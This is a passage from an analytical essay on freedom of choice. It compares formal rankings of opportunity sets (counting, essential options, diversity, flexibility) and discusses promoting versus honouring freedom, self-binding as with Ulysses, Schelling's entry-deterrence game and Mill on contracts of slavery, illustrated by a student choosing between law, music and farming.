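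Her ranking of the sets does not determine the probabilities in these sums. Suppose instead that the two tastes are equally likely, and that she would value law at 12 and music at 2.4 with one, and law at 2.4 and music at 6.4 with the other. The three sets are again worth 7.2, 4.4 and 9.2. So nobody could tell from her ranking whether she thinks it likely that she will prefer law, or merely expects to like it a great deal if she does. Sadowski (2009), in *Conditional Preference for Flexibility*, raises this problem about models of Kreps's kind, and tries to separate beliefs from tastes by letting a person's choice among sets depend on information she receives. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, let her choose among a richer range of objects and so obtained uniqueness results that Kreps could not, in a model that also allows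 people to prefer smaller sets in some circumstances.

### Counting

If the student values freedom for its own sake, perhaps a measure of it should leave her tastes out altogether. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proposed three conditions:

- *No choice:* all sets with only one member offer the same freedom, because none of them leaves anything to choose.
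- *Expansion:* a set of two options offers more freedom than a set containing just one of them.
- *Independence:* adding the same new option to two sets does not change which of them offers more freedom, and neither does removing it from both.

They proved that the only consistent ranking that meets all three conditions ranks sets by the number of options in them. The proof works by swapping one option at a time. By the no-choice condition, {law} and {farming} rank equally. Adding music to both means, by independence, that {law, music} ranks equally with {farming, music}. {Music} and {veterinary medicine} also rank equally, so adding farming to both means that {farming, music} ranks equally with {farming, veterinary medicine}. So {law, music} offers as much freedom as {farming, veterinary medicine}, although the two sets have no option in common. Further swaps show that any two sets of the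 same size rank equally.

The expansion condition ranks {law, music} above {law}. Adding farming to both sets preserves this order, so {law, music, farming} ranks above {law, farming}. Since all two-option sets rank equally, the three-option set also ranks above every other two-option set. Repeating this reasoning puts every larger set above every smaller one.

On this ranking every option adds freedom, as (5) claims. But Pattanaik and Xu called it "the naive principle of simply counting", and the theorem is probably more useful as a reason to re-examine its conditions than as support for counting. Counting also fails for budget sets, which usually contain infinitely many bundles. Pattanaik and Xu later considered measures such as volume, on which a richer consumer can have more freedom than a poorer one even though both can choose from infinitely many bundles.

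The philosopher Hillel Steiner had proposed a different measure of freedom, which divides the number of actions a person is free to do by the number she is either free or unfree to do. A student who can enter three careers out of four scores 0.75. If someone then invents a fifth career and bars her from it, her score falls to 0.6, although she can still do everything she could do before. So a person can preserve all her options and still become less free on Steiner's measure.

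### Two law schools and a hop home

The independence condition gives odd results when options resemble each other. If law at York and law at Leeds are separate options, the no-choice condition ranks {law at York} level with {music}. By independence, the sets stay level when law at Leeds is added to both, so {law at York, law at Leeds} is level with {music, law at Leeds}. But with the first set the student can only choose where to study law, whereas with the second she can choose between two quite different lives. If counting options were the right way to measure freedom, she could also greatly expand hers by applying to forty law schools.

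Sen attacked the no-choice condition with an example in which he wants to walk home from the office. In one case he is allowed only to hop home on one leg, and in the other only to walk normally. Each set has one member, so the condition implies that he is equally free in both cases, which he thought absurd. Barberà and colleagues point out that similar reasoning counts against the expansion condition, since permission to hop hardly makes a man freer if he can already walk. Larger sets raise the same difficulty. If one student can choose among three careers she would love and another among three she would hate, counting options implies that they are equally free.

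We could answer Sen by weighting the options. If walking counts for 10 and hopping for 1, a person who can only walk is freer than one who can only hop, and three good careers outweigh three bad ones. Every option still adds something, so (5) still holds. Barberà and colleagues report that Gravel, Laslier and Trannoy derived a ranking of this form from two conditions: a set always offers more freedom than any smaller set it contains, and merely reallocating options among the members of a society cannot make all of them freer. But weighting doesn't help with York and Leeds, because each law school would still count in full.

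Like Carter, Cote (2021), in *Measuring Freedom, and its Value*, distinguishes the amount of a person's freedom from its value, and argues that the quality of her options affects only the value. On this view, the man who may only hop is worse off than the man who may only walk, but exactly as free. Cote also holds that if freedom is valuable in itself, more of it is always better, other things being equal. This would support (7), but not very strongly, because if being able to hop home adds to the amount of a person's freedom but almost nothing to its value, she has almost no reason to seek it.

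Peter Jones and Robert Sugden, who had proposed the no-choice condition eight years before Pattanaik and Xu, tried to take account of preferences without relying on the agent's own. They called an option significant if some reasonable person in the agent's position would prefer it to everything else in the set. They proved that the no-choice condition conflicts with two claims that seem natural together, that adding a significant option increases freedom and that adding an insignificant one does not. For example, walking is significant when added to {hop}, so {hop, walk} offers more freedom than {hop}. By the no-choice condition, {hop} offers the same freedom as {walk}. Hopping is not significant to anyone who can walk, so {walk} offers the same freedom as {hop, walk}. Together, these steps imply that {hop, walk} offers more freedom than itself, which is a contradiction.

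Sugden later questioned whether significant options always add freedom. A person choosing among three careers may have to think hard if none is obviously best. If she then gains a fourth that is obviously better than all three, she no longer has to. She is better off, but she has less scope for the kind of choosing that John Stuart Mill believed develops a person's faculties. A student who values her freedom for Mill's reason could therefore lose some of what she values by gaining an excellent option.

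One of the rules that Pattanaik and Xu studied later has the same effect. It counts only the options that some reasonable person would like best in the set. Suppose some reasonable people would choose law and the rest would choose music, so that {law, music} scores 2. Adding a career that all of them prefer to both lowers the score to 1. Pattanaik and Xu also examined a version that avoids this by leaving out any option in one set if every reasonable person could do better in the other set. Law and music then no longer count toward the smaller set's score, so the larger set ranks higher, 1 to 0.

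### Essential options

In 1996 the economist Clemens Puppe proposed a weaker condition, that every set should contain at least one option whose removal would reduce freedom. He called such an option essential in that set. In *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings*, Puppe and Xu turn this idea into a rule for comparing two sets. They combine the sets, find the options that are essential in the combined set, and rank higher whichever original set has more of them.

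This rule amounts to counting options if every option is always essential, and to the indirect utility rule if each set has only one essential option. Puppe and Xu also describe a case between these extremes, in which a person can tell only whether an option is at least as good as the status quo. If the status quo is the student's present job in a shop, all the careers at least as good as that job are essential, and worse ones are essential only when none of those is available. Under any version of the rule, adding options never reduces her freedom, and increases it only if they are essential in the enlarged set.

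Puppe's condition excludes a natural view, though Puppe and Xu call it rather mild. Suppose again that freedom requires two careers, that any others make no difference, and that the student has three. Removing any one of them leaves her with two, and so just as free as before, which means that none of the three is essential. Yet she would lose her freedom if she lost two of them. Because the condition concerns only the removal of single options, it can't accommodate options that matter only as a group.

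The rule can also rank sets in a cycle. Puppe and Xu prove this with an abstract example, which we can illustrate with jobs. Suppose a good post at a law firm would make three dull legal jobs pointless, although each of them adds to the student's freedom when she can't have the good post. Music and farming are essential whatever else she has. The three dull jobs rank above {music, farming} by three essential options to two, and {music, farming} ranks above {good post} by two to one. But {good post} ranks above the three dull jobs by one to none, because the good post makes them pointless.

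If the student had to promote her freedom as this rule measures it, she would give up the good post for music and farming, give those up for the three dull jobs, and then give up the dull jobs for the good post. Step (6) requires her to bring about as much freedom as she can, but none of these sets offers the most. Puppe and Xu prove that the rule avoids such circles only if the essential options in each set are the ones in that set that come highest in a single ranking of all the options, which need not be the agent's own.

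### Diversity

Puppe and Xu acknowledge that their rule ignores how similar options are. Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe had developed a measure of diversity that takes similarity into account. *Evaluating Allocations of Freedom* (Sher 2015) illustrates it with means of transport, which may be fast, comfortable or cheap. Each attribute has a value, and a set is worth the sum of the values of the attributes that at least one of its options has.

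Suppose the student values a secure income at 4, making art at 5, outdoor work at 3 and caring for animals at 2. Law offers a secure income, music offers art, and farming offers outdoor work and animals, so her present set is worth 14. Losing law would reduce the set's value by 4, and losing music or farming would reduce it by 5. A second law school would add nothing, which is the right result for York and Leeds. If a vet has a secure income, works outdoors and cares for animals, veterinary medicine would add nothing either. But once she had qualified as a vet, she could lose both law and farming without reducing the set's value, because veterinary medicine has every attribute she valued in them.

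These results depend on the list of attributes. If we add "being a vet" as an attribute with its own value, then adding veterinary medicine does increase the value of the set. If each option has one such attribute, all of these attributes have equal value, and nothing else matters, the measure counts options. So people can choose attributes that support whatever view of (5) they already hold.

Sher reports that ranking sets by diversity is formally equivalent to ranking them by preference for flexibility. To illustrate with counting, suppose the student expects to want exactly one of four careers, each equally likely, and to value that career at 4 and the others at 0. In Kreps's formula, each career in her set then contributes ¼ × 4 = 1, so the set is worth the number of careers in it. She therefore ranks every set exactly as she would if she valued the number of careers for its own sake.

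We therefore can't learn from a ranking of sets whether a person values her options as means or as ends. We would have to ask her why she ranks them that way, or see whether she still wants the options of law and music once she is certain about farming. Sher notes that the two interpretations also require different information. To measure flexibility, we need to know what people are likely to prefer, while to measure diversity, we need to judge how important the ability to bring about each attribute is to a person's freedom.

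Sher describes a woman, Ann, who is so loyal to the government that she would never criticise it. Being able to criticise it has no instrumental value for her, but many people would still object if the government took that option away. As with Vasilij in Moscow, they may be objecting to the government's power over her and not to the loss of an option as such. Sher measures the value of a set by combining its instrumental value, which he calls option value, with its *access value*, the value of having access to certain attributes whether or not one ever uses that access. He proves that, under certain conditions, the overall value must be a weighted average of the two.

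Suppose the student is certain she will choose law, so music adds nothing to her option value. If music adds 5 to her access value, and access value has a weight of one fifth, she still loses 1 when she loses the option of music. This shows where (1) enters the calculation, but the weight is a value judgement that the proof does not determine.

### Secure and insecure options

Most of these rules treat an option as either in the set or out of it. The uncle's offer of a place on the farm then counts for as much as a signed lease would, although he could withdraw the offer tomorrow. Cote constructs measures that take account of how capable a person is of taking an option, which weakness of will can affect, and how robustly the option is available, meaning how much about the world would have to change for her to lose it. The concern with robustness rests on the idea that if another person can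 easily stop me from doing something, I do it only with his permission.

Philosophers disagree about whether a particular freedom can come in degrees. Cote reports that Felix Oppenheim thought an unscalable wall restricts a person's movement more than a tall wall that an exceptionally fit person could climb. Carter, who defended the non-specific value of freedom, holds that a person is either free or unfree to perform any given action. But someone who agrees with Carter about today's options can still accept that some of them are more likely than others to last.

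A simple measure of this kind, cruder than Cote's, scores each career between 0 and 1 by how secure it is and adds up the scores. If law scores 0.8, music 0.9 and farming 0.3, the student's total is 2.0. A lease that raised farming to 0.9 would bring her total to 2.6, while adding veterinary medicine at 0.4 would bring it only to 2.4. By this measure, the lease would increase her freedom more than a fourth career would, although she would still have the same three options.

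People who try to keep their options open can make an option less secure for others. Sher compares owning a bicycle with sharing one. When he wants to ride the shared bicycle, there is a one in six chance that someone else does too. But people who think they may want it soon keep it in their rooms, so he finds it missing one time in three. If everyone acted on a commitment to preserve access to the bicycle, they could all have less access to it.

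A list of options also leaves out why an option is missing. Barberà and colleagues consider a man who cannot have a career as a footballer, either because he has a physical handicap or because the state has banned black players. Arguably, he loses more freedom if the cause is the ban, even though the careers left to him may be the same in both cases.

### Losing an option and gaining one

If a rule only compares sets, losing an option and gaining it are the same comparison in opposite directions. Suppose {law, music} is better than {law}. Then a student with both options ends up with a worse set if she loses music, and a student with only law ends up with a better set if she gains it. So if losing an option always makes a set worse, gaining one always makes it better. Someone who thinks the student must preserve *all* her options, but need not expand them, can't base this view on such a rule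 alone, though they could still reject (6).

For a particular set, however, a person can lose by giving up any option yet gain nothing from a new one. On the diversity measure, the student would lose by giving up any of her three careers, but she would gain nothing from the added option of becoming a vet. Kreps's rule gives a similar result for {law, music}, since losing either career would leave her worse off and adding farming would not help. A person can therefore have reason to keep every option she has and no reason to look for more, but only because of which options she already has.

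The rules differ further over exchanges. If we count options, the student becomes freer when she gives up farming for two new careers. In a paper on markets, Sen assumed that one set offers at least as much freedom as another only if it contains the other. On that assumption, her old and new sets can't be ranked, because neither contains the other. Barberà and colleagues consider the assumption extremely strong, but nobody can use it to justify replacing a person's most important option with two trivial ones.

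The table shows whether, on each rule, a loss or a gain matters regardless of what else is in the set.

| Rule | Is losing an option always a loss? | Is gaining an option always a gain? |
|---|---|---|
| Best option only (indirect utility) | No, only if nothing as good remains | No, only if it beats everything in the set |
| Flexibility | No, only if it would be the sole best option under some possible taste | No, only if it would be the sole best option under some possible taste |
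| Number of options | Yes | Yes |
| Sum of positive weights | Yes | Yes |
| Number of options that some reasonable person would like best | No, and it can be a gain | No, and it can be a loss |
| Essential options | No, only if the option is essential | No, only if it is essential in the enlarged set |
| Diversity | No, only if no remaining option has one of its valued attributes | No, only if it brings a valued attribute that the set lacks |
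| Options weighted by security | Yes, but a small one if the option was insecure | Yes, but a small one if the option is insecure |
| Containment | Yes | Yes |

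## Giving up options while valuing freedom

A person can agree that one set of options offers more freedom than another and still not try to get the freer set. The student may accept that having a fourth career to choose from would make her freer, and ask why she should go to any trouble to get that option. Step (6) is the claim that valuing something as an end means promoting it, and it is supposed to give her the reason.

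### Promoting and honouring

The philosopher Philip Pettit distinguishes between promoting a value and honouring it. In an essay summarised by the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (*Consequentialism by Philip Pettit*, 2009), he imagines someone who decides that nothing matters more than the study of history. She honours that value by becoming a historian and promotes it by doing whatever leads to the most study of history. Usually the same choice does both. But if she is a poor scholar and a gifted fundraiser, she may have to give up her own research and raise money for other people's to promote the study of history. Pettit also imagines a liberal government facing a movement that has a real chance of restoring authoritarian rule. A government that honours liberty lets the movement organise, while one that promotes liberty may have to ban it, because the ban takes away less liberty than it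 protects.

Consequentialists think that promotion is the right response to every value. Pettit (2024) defends this view in *Direct Consequentialism, Unlimited* and takes promoting to mean maximising. He thinks it is irrational to settle for enough of a good when getting more is just as easy, unless settling is an indirect way of getting the most. His theory concerns goods that count equally whoever enjoys them, so it might imply that the student should go to law school to defend other people's freedom. According to step (6), she should promote her own freedom in the way Pettit thinks people should promote everyone's.

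T. M. Scanlon argued in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) that valuing something need not mean producing more of it. His main example is friendship. If a man betrayed one friend to make several new ones, nobody would think this showed how much he valued friendship. Someone who values friendship is loyal to her friends, spends time with them and cares how their lives go. She may also be glad when other people have friends, but this is less central. Scanlon concluded that understanding a value requires knowing what it gives us reason to do, and that bringing about more of the thing is only one possibility.

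In *Value and Friendship*, Thomas Hurka (2006) allows that the promoting view may well be false, but argues that it can explain Scanlon's example of friendship. He thinks friendship consists in having the right attitudes to the good and bad things in a friend's life, which have more value from the friend's point of view than similar things in a stranger's life. The man who betrays his friend therefore does badly even by the promoting view's standard, because he sacrifices what should matter most to him to get more of something that matters less.

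Freedom is less like friendship than Scanlon's argument requires. A young woman who joins the army for five years so that it will pay for her degree accepts much less freedom now for more later. Nobody would say that she doesn't understand what freedom is, though we might say that the man who trades in his friend doesn't understand friendship. People treat freedom within a single life as something they can save up, and that counts in favour of promotion. But a person who has ten good careers open to her and shows no interest in an eleventh doesn't seem to value her freedom any less than someone who goes looking for one.

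Pettit argues that honouring a neutral good amounts to promoting a different good, one that refers to the agent. A person who honours respect, for instance, promotes her own respectful treatment of others rather than respect in general. If this is right, a student who says she honours her freedom instead of promoting it is still promoting something, namely her not betraying it. But she can achieve that completely with three careers open to her, or with two, and a fourth would not help. So Pettit's translation defends the wording of (6) but does not support (7), which needs her to promote the quantity of freedom that (5) measures.

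The case for promotion rests mainly on simplicity. According to Philosophical Disquisitions, people who believe in honouring usually admit that some goods, such as prosperity, call for promotion. They then have two kinds of response to value where consequentialists have one, and they must explain which response each good calls for. For freedom, the latitude in Kant's duty to develop one's talents suggests an explanation. A person's freedom gives her a reason to have options. Once she has them, she also has reason to choose among them. If she responds in this way, she values her freedom as an end, and (6) is false as a general claim about valuing.

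A weaker version of (6) is easier to believe. Valuing freedom seems to give a person at least some reason to accept more of it when doing so has no drawbacks, even if it doesn't commit her to seeking more. Suppose the vet school offers the student a place that she can take up at any time in the next twenty years, with no fees, no paperwork and no pressure from her parents. If she thinks the offer adds to her freedom and turns it down anyway, we could fairly ask what reason she has to refuse it.

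### The most freedom a person could have

If promoting means maximising, a person who promotes her freedom needs some idea of what the most freedom would be, and political philosophers have had trouble defining this. In 1971, Rawls's first principle of justice gave everyone a right to the *most extensive* system of basic liberties compatible with the same liberties for all. His example was a debate, which needs rules about who speaks when. H. L. A. Hart objected in 1973 that such rules don't increase the total amount of liberty. They restrict the liberty to speak whenever one likes for the sake of another liberty that we consider more valuable, so we have to compare the liberties' worth, not their extent. Rawls largely accepted the criticism. In 1982 he changed the principle to require a "fully adequate" scheme of liberties, which he said was not meant to maximise anything.

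An individual has a further difficulty, which is that it takes time to acquire options. Suppose the student has forty working years ahead of her. She can enter three careers already and can qualify for another with each year of training. If we measure her freedom by the number of careers open to her multiplied by the years she has left to use them, then after *n* years of training her score is

(3 + *n*) × (40 − *n*)

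Without further training she scores 120. She gets the highest possible score, 462, by training for eighteen or nineteen years. By then she can enter more than twenty careers and has about twenty years left to do so. Few people would want to live like this, however much they cared about freedom.

A promoter can reply that the fault lies in how we measured freedom. Suppose instead that the second career adds 1 unit of freedom a year, the third ½, the fourth ¼ and so on. The student then scores 1.5 × 40 = 60 with no more training, 68.3 after one year, 71.3 after two, 71.7 after three and 70.9 after four, so on this measure she should train for three years. This is less absurd, but she would still spend three years training for careers she doesn't want to enter, and a slightly different rate of decline would change the answer.

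Pettit thinks we should try to make people happy rather than create more happy people, because we promote happiness out of care for people, not for happiness as an abstract quantity. Similarly, the student presumably values her freedom because she cares about living as someone who chooses. A higher score matters to her only if it affects that, and adding careers beyond the first few hardly does.

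### Every choice closes something

The student cannot preserve all her options and also use her freedom. If she spends September with an orchestra, she can't spend it at law school or on the farm, and after some years the law school and her uncle will have given her place to someone else. The problem of exercise is that any choice that matters closes options, so an agent that only ever preserved its options would never make such a choice.

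Waiting doesn't help her much. If she puts off the decision until Saturday, she misses Friday's deadline, and she could have practised during the time she spends deciding. Time passes whatever an agent does, so it can't preserve all its options and can at most try to lose as few as possible. A student who lived by that rule would renew every application, keep up every skill a little, and put off entering a career until only one was left.

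The student who never chooses would resemble a miser who keeps the power to buy things but never buys any. The miser is not obviously inconsistent if he values being able to buy. If the student values only being *able* to choose, she likewise loses nothing by never choosing. De Beauvoir would say that she had not willed her freedom at all, because willing it requires a particular project.

Another objection doesn't depend on de Beauvoir. Suppose valuing her freedom committed the student never to close an option. Then she could not enter law without contradicting her own values, because that would close music, and she could not enter music, because that would close law. Her values would rule out every career, even though nobody was stopping her. Ruling out every option in order to protect it is a strange way to value the freedom to choose among them, so (4) can't require her to keep all her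 options open.

### The capacity to choose again

A natural reply is that the student may give up as many options as she likes, provided she can still choose afterwards. On this view, exercising freedom doesn't use it up, just as singing one night doesn't leave a singer with less of a voice the next. She can join the orchestra, marry and sell the spare cello, but she should not take a drug that would destroy her judgement or hand control of her life to someone else.

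This reply allows ordinary commitments and rules out the choices that most people would regard as throwing freedom away, but as it stands it requires too little. Raz's man in the pit can choose again every minute, but only among trivial options. The student must therefore keep the capacity to choose again from something like an adequate range, which brings back the question of how many options an adequate range needs.

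The reply may also be too demanding. A firefighter who goes back into a burning building knows that this may be the last thing she ever chooses. If valuing freedom forbids any choice that could end one's choosing, she has acted against her freedom, and that seems wrong. Everyone makes a last choice at some point, so valuing freedom can't require us to avoid making one. A promoter would say that the firefighter gives up some of her own freedom for something that matters more. Someone who honours freedom can add that she is using her freedom, while a person who drinks until she no longer cares what happens to her is merely losing it.

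It also matters how soon she can choose again. A sailor who signs on for a two-year voyage can't leave in mid-ocean, and a surgeon can't reconsider her career halfway through an operation. Neither has lost the capacity to choose again, but the sailor must wait two years to use it and the surgeon an afternoon. Any fixed limit on the wait would be arbitrary. Whether a wait is acceptable seems to depend on how long it is compared with the life she has left, and on whether she can expect to be much the same person, with her judgement intact, when it ends.

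Even with these repairs, the reply supports only part of the argument. It gives the student a reason to look after her judgement, her health and a reasonable range of options, as the revised version of (2) did. It gives her no reason to look for a fourth career, because she can choose again quite well with three.

### Promises and careers

Some options exist only for people who have given up others. An orchestra might offer the student solo parts if she promises to stay for three seasons, but not if she remains free to leave for law school at Christmas. By promising, she gives up the option of leaving early and gains the option of playing the solos. Similarly, to have the option of operating on a heart, a person must spend ten years or more becoming a surgeon, and in those years she loses the chance to do most of the other things she might have done.

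The power to bind oneself is itself an option, and often a valuable one. The American economist Thomas Schelling made this point about promises in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) with an example from company law. Textbooks list the right to sue and the right to be sued among the privileges of a corporation. The second is a privilege, even though nobody wants to be sued, because a company that no one could sue could not give anyone a reason to trust it, and so would find it hard to borrow money or sign a contract.

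It matters how hard a promise is to withdraw from. John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), thought that people should generally keep their engagements, but should be able to release one another from those that concern nobody else. He doubted that any contracts except those about money should rule out withdrawal entirely. The Prussian scholar Wilhelm von Humboldt had gone further, arguing that the law should never enforce a contract for personal services beyond a limited time, and that either partner should be able to end a marriage just by declaring the wish to.

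Mill replied that Humboldt had left out what promises do to other people. If I encourage someone to plan her life around what I will do, I acquire obligations to her that something else may outweigh but that I can't ignore. If we have children, we both have obligations to them too. Mill thought these obligations should make little difference to a person's *legal* freedom to withdraw, but a great difference to her *moral* freedom. The student can use this distinction. If she walks out of the orchestra in the second season, no court will make her play, so she still has the option of leaving. But her promise has taken away the option of leaving without wronging anyone.

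An agent that must preserve each of its options has to count both the promise and the surgeon's training as losses, whatever they lead to. Someone who promotes her freedom compares what she gives up with what she gains, and should accept if she gains more. Someone who honours her freedom may accept or refuse, because either way the decision is hers and she can choose again after three seasons. This last view is closest to how people usually think about such offers, since they don't accuse a cellist of caring too little about freedom for signing a three-year contract or for refusing one.

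### Ulysses and the television

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. On Circe's advice he plugs his crew's ears with wax and has the men tie him to the mast. When he hears the song he signals to them to let him go, and they tie him tighter. Without the ropes he could have plugged his own ears and heard nothing, or listened and died. By giving up the option of going to the Sirens, he was able to hear them and survive.

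Whether Ulysses had a third option, to listen without ropes and not steer for the rocks, depends on how much control he had over his later self. Pettit discusses a more ordinary case. Someone with a poor record of delivering reviews is invited to review a book that he thinks deserves one. If he can rely on his later self, he ought to accept and write the review. If he can't, he ought to decline, treating his later self almost as someone else. Ulysses knew that he could not rely on himself once the singing started, so the ropes took away only his power to do what he would have regretted if he had survived.

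The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer gave a formal account of temptation in *Temptation and Self-Control* (2001). Kreps had assumed that adding options never makes a set worse. Gul and Pesendorfer replaced this with the condition that if set A is at least as good as set B, then the two combined are no better than A and no worse than B. With some standard technical conditions, a person's ranking of sets then takes the form

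V(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y)

where x and y range over the options in A. Here u measures how good an option is in her own cool judgement, and v measures how strongly it tempts her when she has to choose. She picks the option with the highest sum of the two, and pays a cost for resisting whatever tempts her most.

Suppose an evening's practice has u = 10 and v = 0 for the student, and an evening of television has u = 4 and v = 5. Then:

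- {practice} is worth 10 + 0 − 0 = 10
- {television} is worth 4 + 5 − 5 = 4
- {practice, television} is worth 10 + 0 − 5 = 5

With both available she still practises, since 10 is more than 9, but resisting the television halves the value of the evening. If the television's pull rises from 5 to 8, its sum becomes 12 and she watches it. The pair is then worth 12 − 8 = 4, no better than television alone. In both cases she has good reason to leave the television at a friend's house.

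This is a reason to have fewer options, but it concerns her welfare. The formula doesn't measure how free she is, and she can consistently say that she is freer with a television and better off without one. A defender of positive liberty may disagree in the second case and say that a person who gives in to temptation was never free to practise. She was free to practise on the definition of an option used throughout this report, because she could have practised if she had chosen to. But if the temptation were so strong that she could not, getting rid of the television would replace one option with another, and she would not lose any freedom even on a simple count of options.

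It is less clear what honouring freedom requires in Ulysses's case, because he makes two conflicting choices. The sailors follow the earlier one, which he made with a clear head and with this situation in mind. That seems right partly because he will agree with it again in an hour. It would be different if the student, at twenty, made her uncle swear never to let her go back to music and then, at forty, begged him to release her. By then she may have learned something, and an oath meant to stop her from changing her mind, rather than to protect her judgement from temptation, may hold her to a mistake.

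### The shop that could not share

Ulysses gained by binding himself because he could not trust his own later choice. Schelling showed that a person with perfect self-control can also gain by having fewer options, because other people respond to what she is able to do. A general who burns the bridge behind his army can no longer retreat, and an enemy who sees this may decide not to attack.

In a simple game, the owner of the only bakery in a town, the incumbent, learns that a rival is thinking of opening another. If the rival enters, the incumbent can accommodate her by sharing the market or fight her with a price war.

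| Outcome | Incumbent gets | Entrant gets |
|---|---|---|
| No entry | 4 | 0 |
| Entry, and the incumbent accommodates | 2 | 1 |
| Entry, and the incumbent fights | 0 | −1 |

We solve the game by starting with the last move. Once the rival has opened her shop, the incumbent gets 2 from accommodating her and 0 from fighting, so he accommodates. He may threaten a price war beforehand, but the rival can work this out and will not believe him. She expects 1 from entering and 0 from staying out, so she enters, and the incumbent gets 2.

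The incumbent could give up his option to accommodate by signing contracts with his customers that oblige him to undercut any new bakery, with a penalty for breach of more than 2. Sharing the market would then leave him worse off than a price war. He could still accommodate and pay the penalty, but the rival will reason as if he couldn't. If she enters, he will fight and she will get −1, so she stays out. The incumbent gets 4, twice what he got when he had the option to accommodate.

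The contracts deter the rival only if she finds out about them. If she doesn't, she enters, and the incumbent has to fight and gets 0. Let *p* be the probability that she finds out in time. The incumbent can expect 4*p* with the contracts and 2 without them, so he should sign only if *p* is more than one half.

His payoff rose, but his freedom fell if we count what he can do after a rival enters, since he now has one option instead of two. His freedom to obtain did rise for one end, because he wanted to keep the town to himself and now he can. But he can no longer live peaceably beside a competitor, and he might come to want that if the rival turned out to be his daughter.

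Suppose the town council, for its own reasons, forbids bakers to share the market. The rival still stays out and the incumbent still gets 4, but he has chosen nothing and can no longer do something he could do before. It would be odd to say that the council had made him freer, though he may well be grateful to it. When he signs the contracts himself, he gets the same 4, but he also had an earlier option that most accounts of the game leave out, which was whether to bind himself. That earlier option adds to his freedom, while losing the later one adds only to his payoff.

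Schelling's point therefore does not refute (5), and it gives an agent that values freedom a reason to want the power to bind itself, as in the example of the company that others can sue. It also shows that an agent that cares about results will sometimes give something up to have fewer options. If the incumbent valued his freedom as an end as well as his profits, he would have to weigh the loss of an option against a gain of 2.

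### Mill's contract of slavery

The hardest case is when someone chooses to give up the freedom to choose. Near the end of *On Liberty*, Mill considers a person who sells himself as a slave. He observes that in most civilised countries neither the law nor public opinion would enforce the agreement, and he agrees with this. His view is surprising because the book argues that society should leave adults alone in matters that concern only themselves.

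Mill would leave people's voluntary choices alone because a person's choice is evidence that he finds what he chooses desirable or at least bearable, and because he generally does best if others let him pursue his good in his own way. But a man who sells himself into slavery gives up all later use of his liberty. He "defeats, in his own case, the very purpose" for which others let him dispose of his life. His remaining a slave is then no evidence that slavery suits him, because he can't leave. Mill concludes that the principle of freedom cannot require that a person "should be free not to be free".

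One of the two arguments here concerns evidence. If a servant can leave every Friday and has stayed for ten years, we have some reason to think that the arrangement suits her. A slave's staying gives us no such reason, because he can't leave. The Mill scholar C. L. Ten observes that if the servitude lasted for a limited time, or if the slave could reclaim his liberty at fixed intervals, the contract would differ only in degree from others that restrict freedom. Ten adds that Mill's argument supports only the law's refusal to recognise a contract that would hold someone to slavery. Under that argument, a person may still live as another's slave for as long as he is willing to.

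Mill's other argument, that such a contract defeats the purpose of freedom, is less secure. If the purpose is for people to direct their own lives, a man who chooses slavery fulfils it once and can never do so again. Whether this defeats the purpose depends on whether the purpose is to use freedom or to keep it. Mill says that his reasoning applies far beyond slavery, but that the necessities of life limit it, because they constantly require us to accept some restriction on our freedom.

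Critics reply that forbidding the contract removes an option. Robert Nozick wrote in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that he believed a free society would allow a person to sell himself into slavery. For example, a father might have a child who needs an operation he can't afford, and a rich man might offer to pay for it in return for a lifetime's service. If the father can legally walk away the next morning, the rich man won't pay. The father can still serve him every day if he likes, but he has lost the only option that could have saved his child. By (5), Mill's rule makes him less free on the day he would have signed.

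An agent that promotes its own freedom would consider its whole life. The father loses one option under Mill's rule and keeps decades of others, so promoting his freedom will nearly always count against signing, and in favour of a law that stops him. But if he would serve for ten years and then receive a fortune that gave him far more options than he had lost, promoting his freedom would require him to sign, just as it required the young woman to join the army. If he faced execution next week and a master could save him, even the narrow life of a slave would leave him more options than death. And if he promoted everyone's freedom equally, he might have to sell himself to buy the freedom of two slaves.

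Honouring his own freedom would lead the father to refuse such bargains, at least where they make him another man's property, no matter how much freedom he could gain from them later. He may still sign because he thinks his child's life matters more. He would then be acting against his freedom for the sake of something else, but he could still value it, just as someone who breaks a promise in an emergency can still care about keeping promises.

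It is harder to say what other people must do to honour his freedom. They could let the contract stand, on the ground that a ban treats him as unfit to judge for himself. Or they could refuse to help anyone own him, out of respect for him as someone who will keep making choices after he signs.

These two responses conflict less than they seem to, because the law has to act only later, when the father has changed his mind and the master asks a court to bring him back. A court that refuses is declining to help one man use force against another, and it does not stop the father from doing anything. So a state can honour the father's freedom by leaving him alone both when he signs and when he walks out, though this denies him the power to make a promise that a rich man would pay for.

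## An agent whose fixed objective is something other than freedom

The father who signs away his liberty to pay for his child's operation may still value that liberty. Suppose instead that the student doesn't value her freedom for its own sake, so step (1) is false of her. Her only final goal is to raise as much money as she can for a flood wall her village needs. She did not choose this goal, and she can't change it by thinking about it. She would be as happy with a career someone assigned her as with one she chose, if both raised the same money.

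Most of the argument then doesn't apply to her. Steps (2) and (5) may be true, but they concern freedom, which she doesn't care about, and (6) requires her only to promote the wall. Step (3) still applies, and it constrains her more than most people because they can usually give up an end if the means are too burdensome, while she can't. She must take the necessary means or discover that they weren't necessary. This leaves her with a version of (4) that protects only the means to a single goal. Whether it gives her a reason to keep her options or look for more depends on whether those options would help her promote the wall.

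### A second-best career

Suppose that law would raise 10 units of money over her working life, music 6 and farming 4, and that she would raise nothing if she ended up with no career. If law is certain to be available, her three options together are worth 10 to her, the same as law alone. Music and farming add nothing, as on the indirect utility rule, and she should let them go if keeping them costs any money.

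Now suppose there is a probability of 0.3 that law will fall through. Then:

- law with no fallback is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7
- law with a secure fallback in farming is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2
- law with a secure fallback in music is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 = 8.8
- law with both fallbacks is worth 8.8

Keeping music open as a fallback adds 1.8 units to the wall. Farming would add 1.2 if it were her only fallback, but it adds nothing once music is secure, because she would never farm when she could play. She should therefore be willing to give up as much as 1.8 units to keep music open. If lessons and lost earnings would take 2 units from the wall, she should sell the cello.

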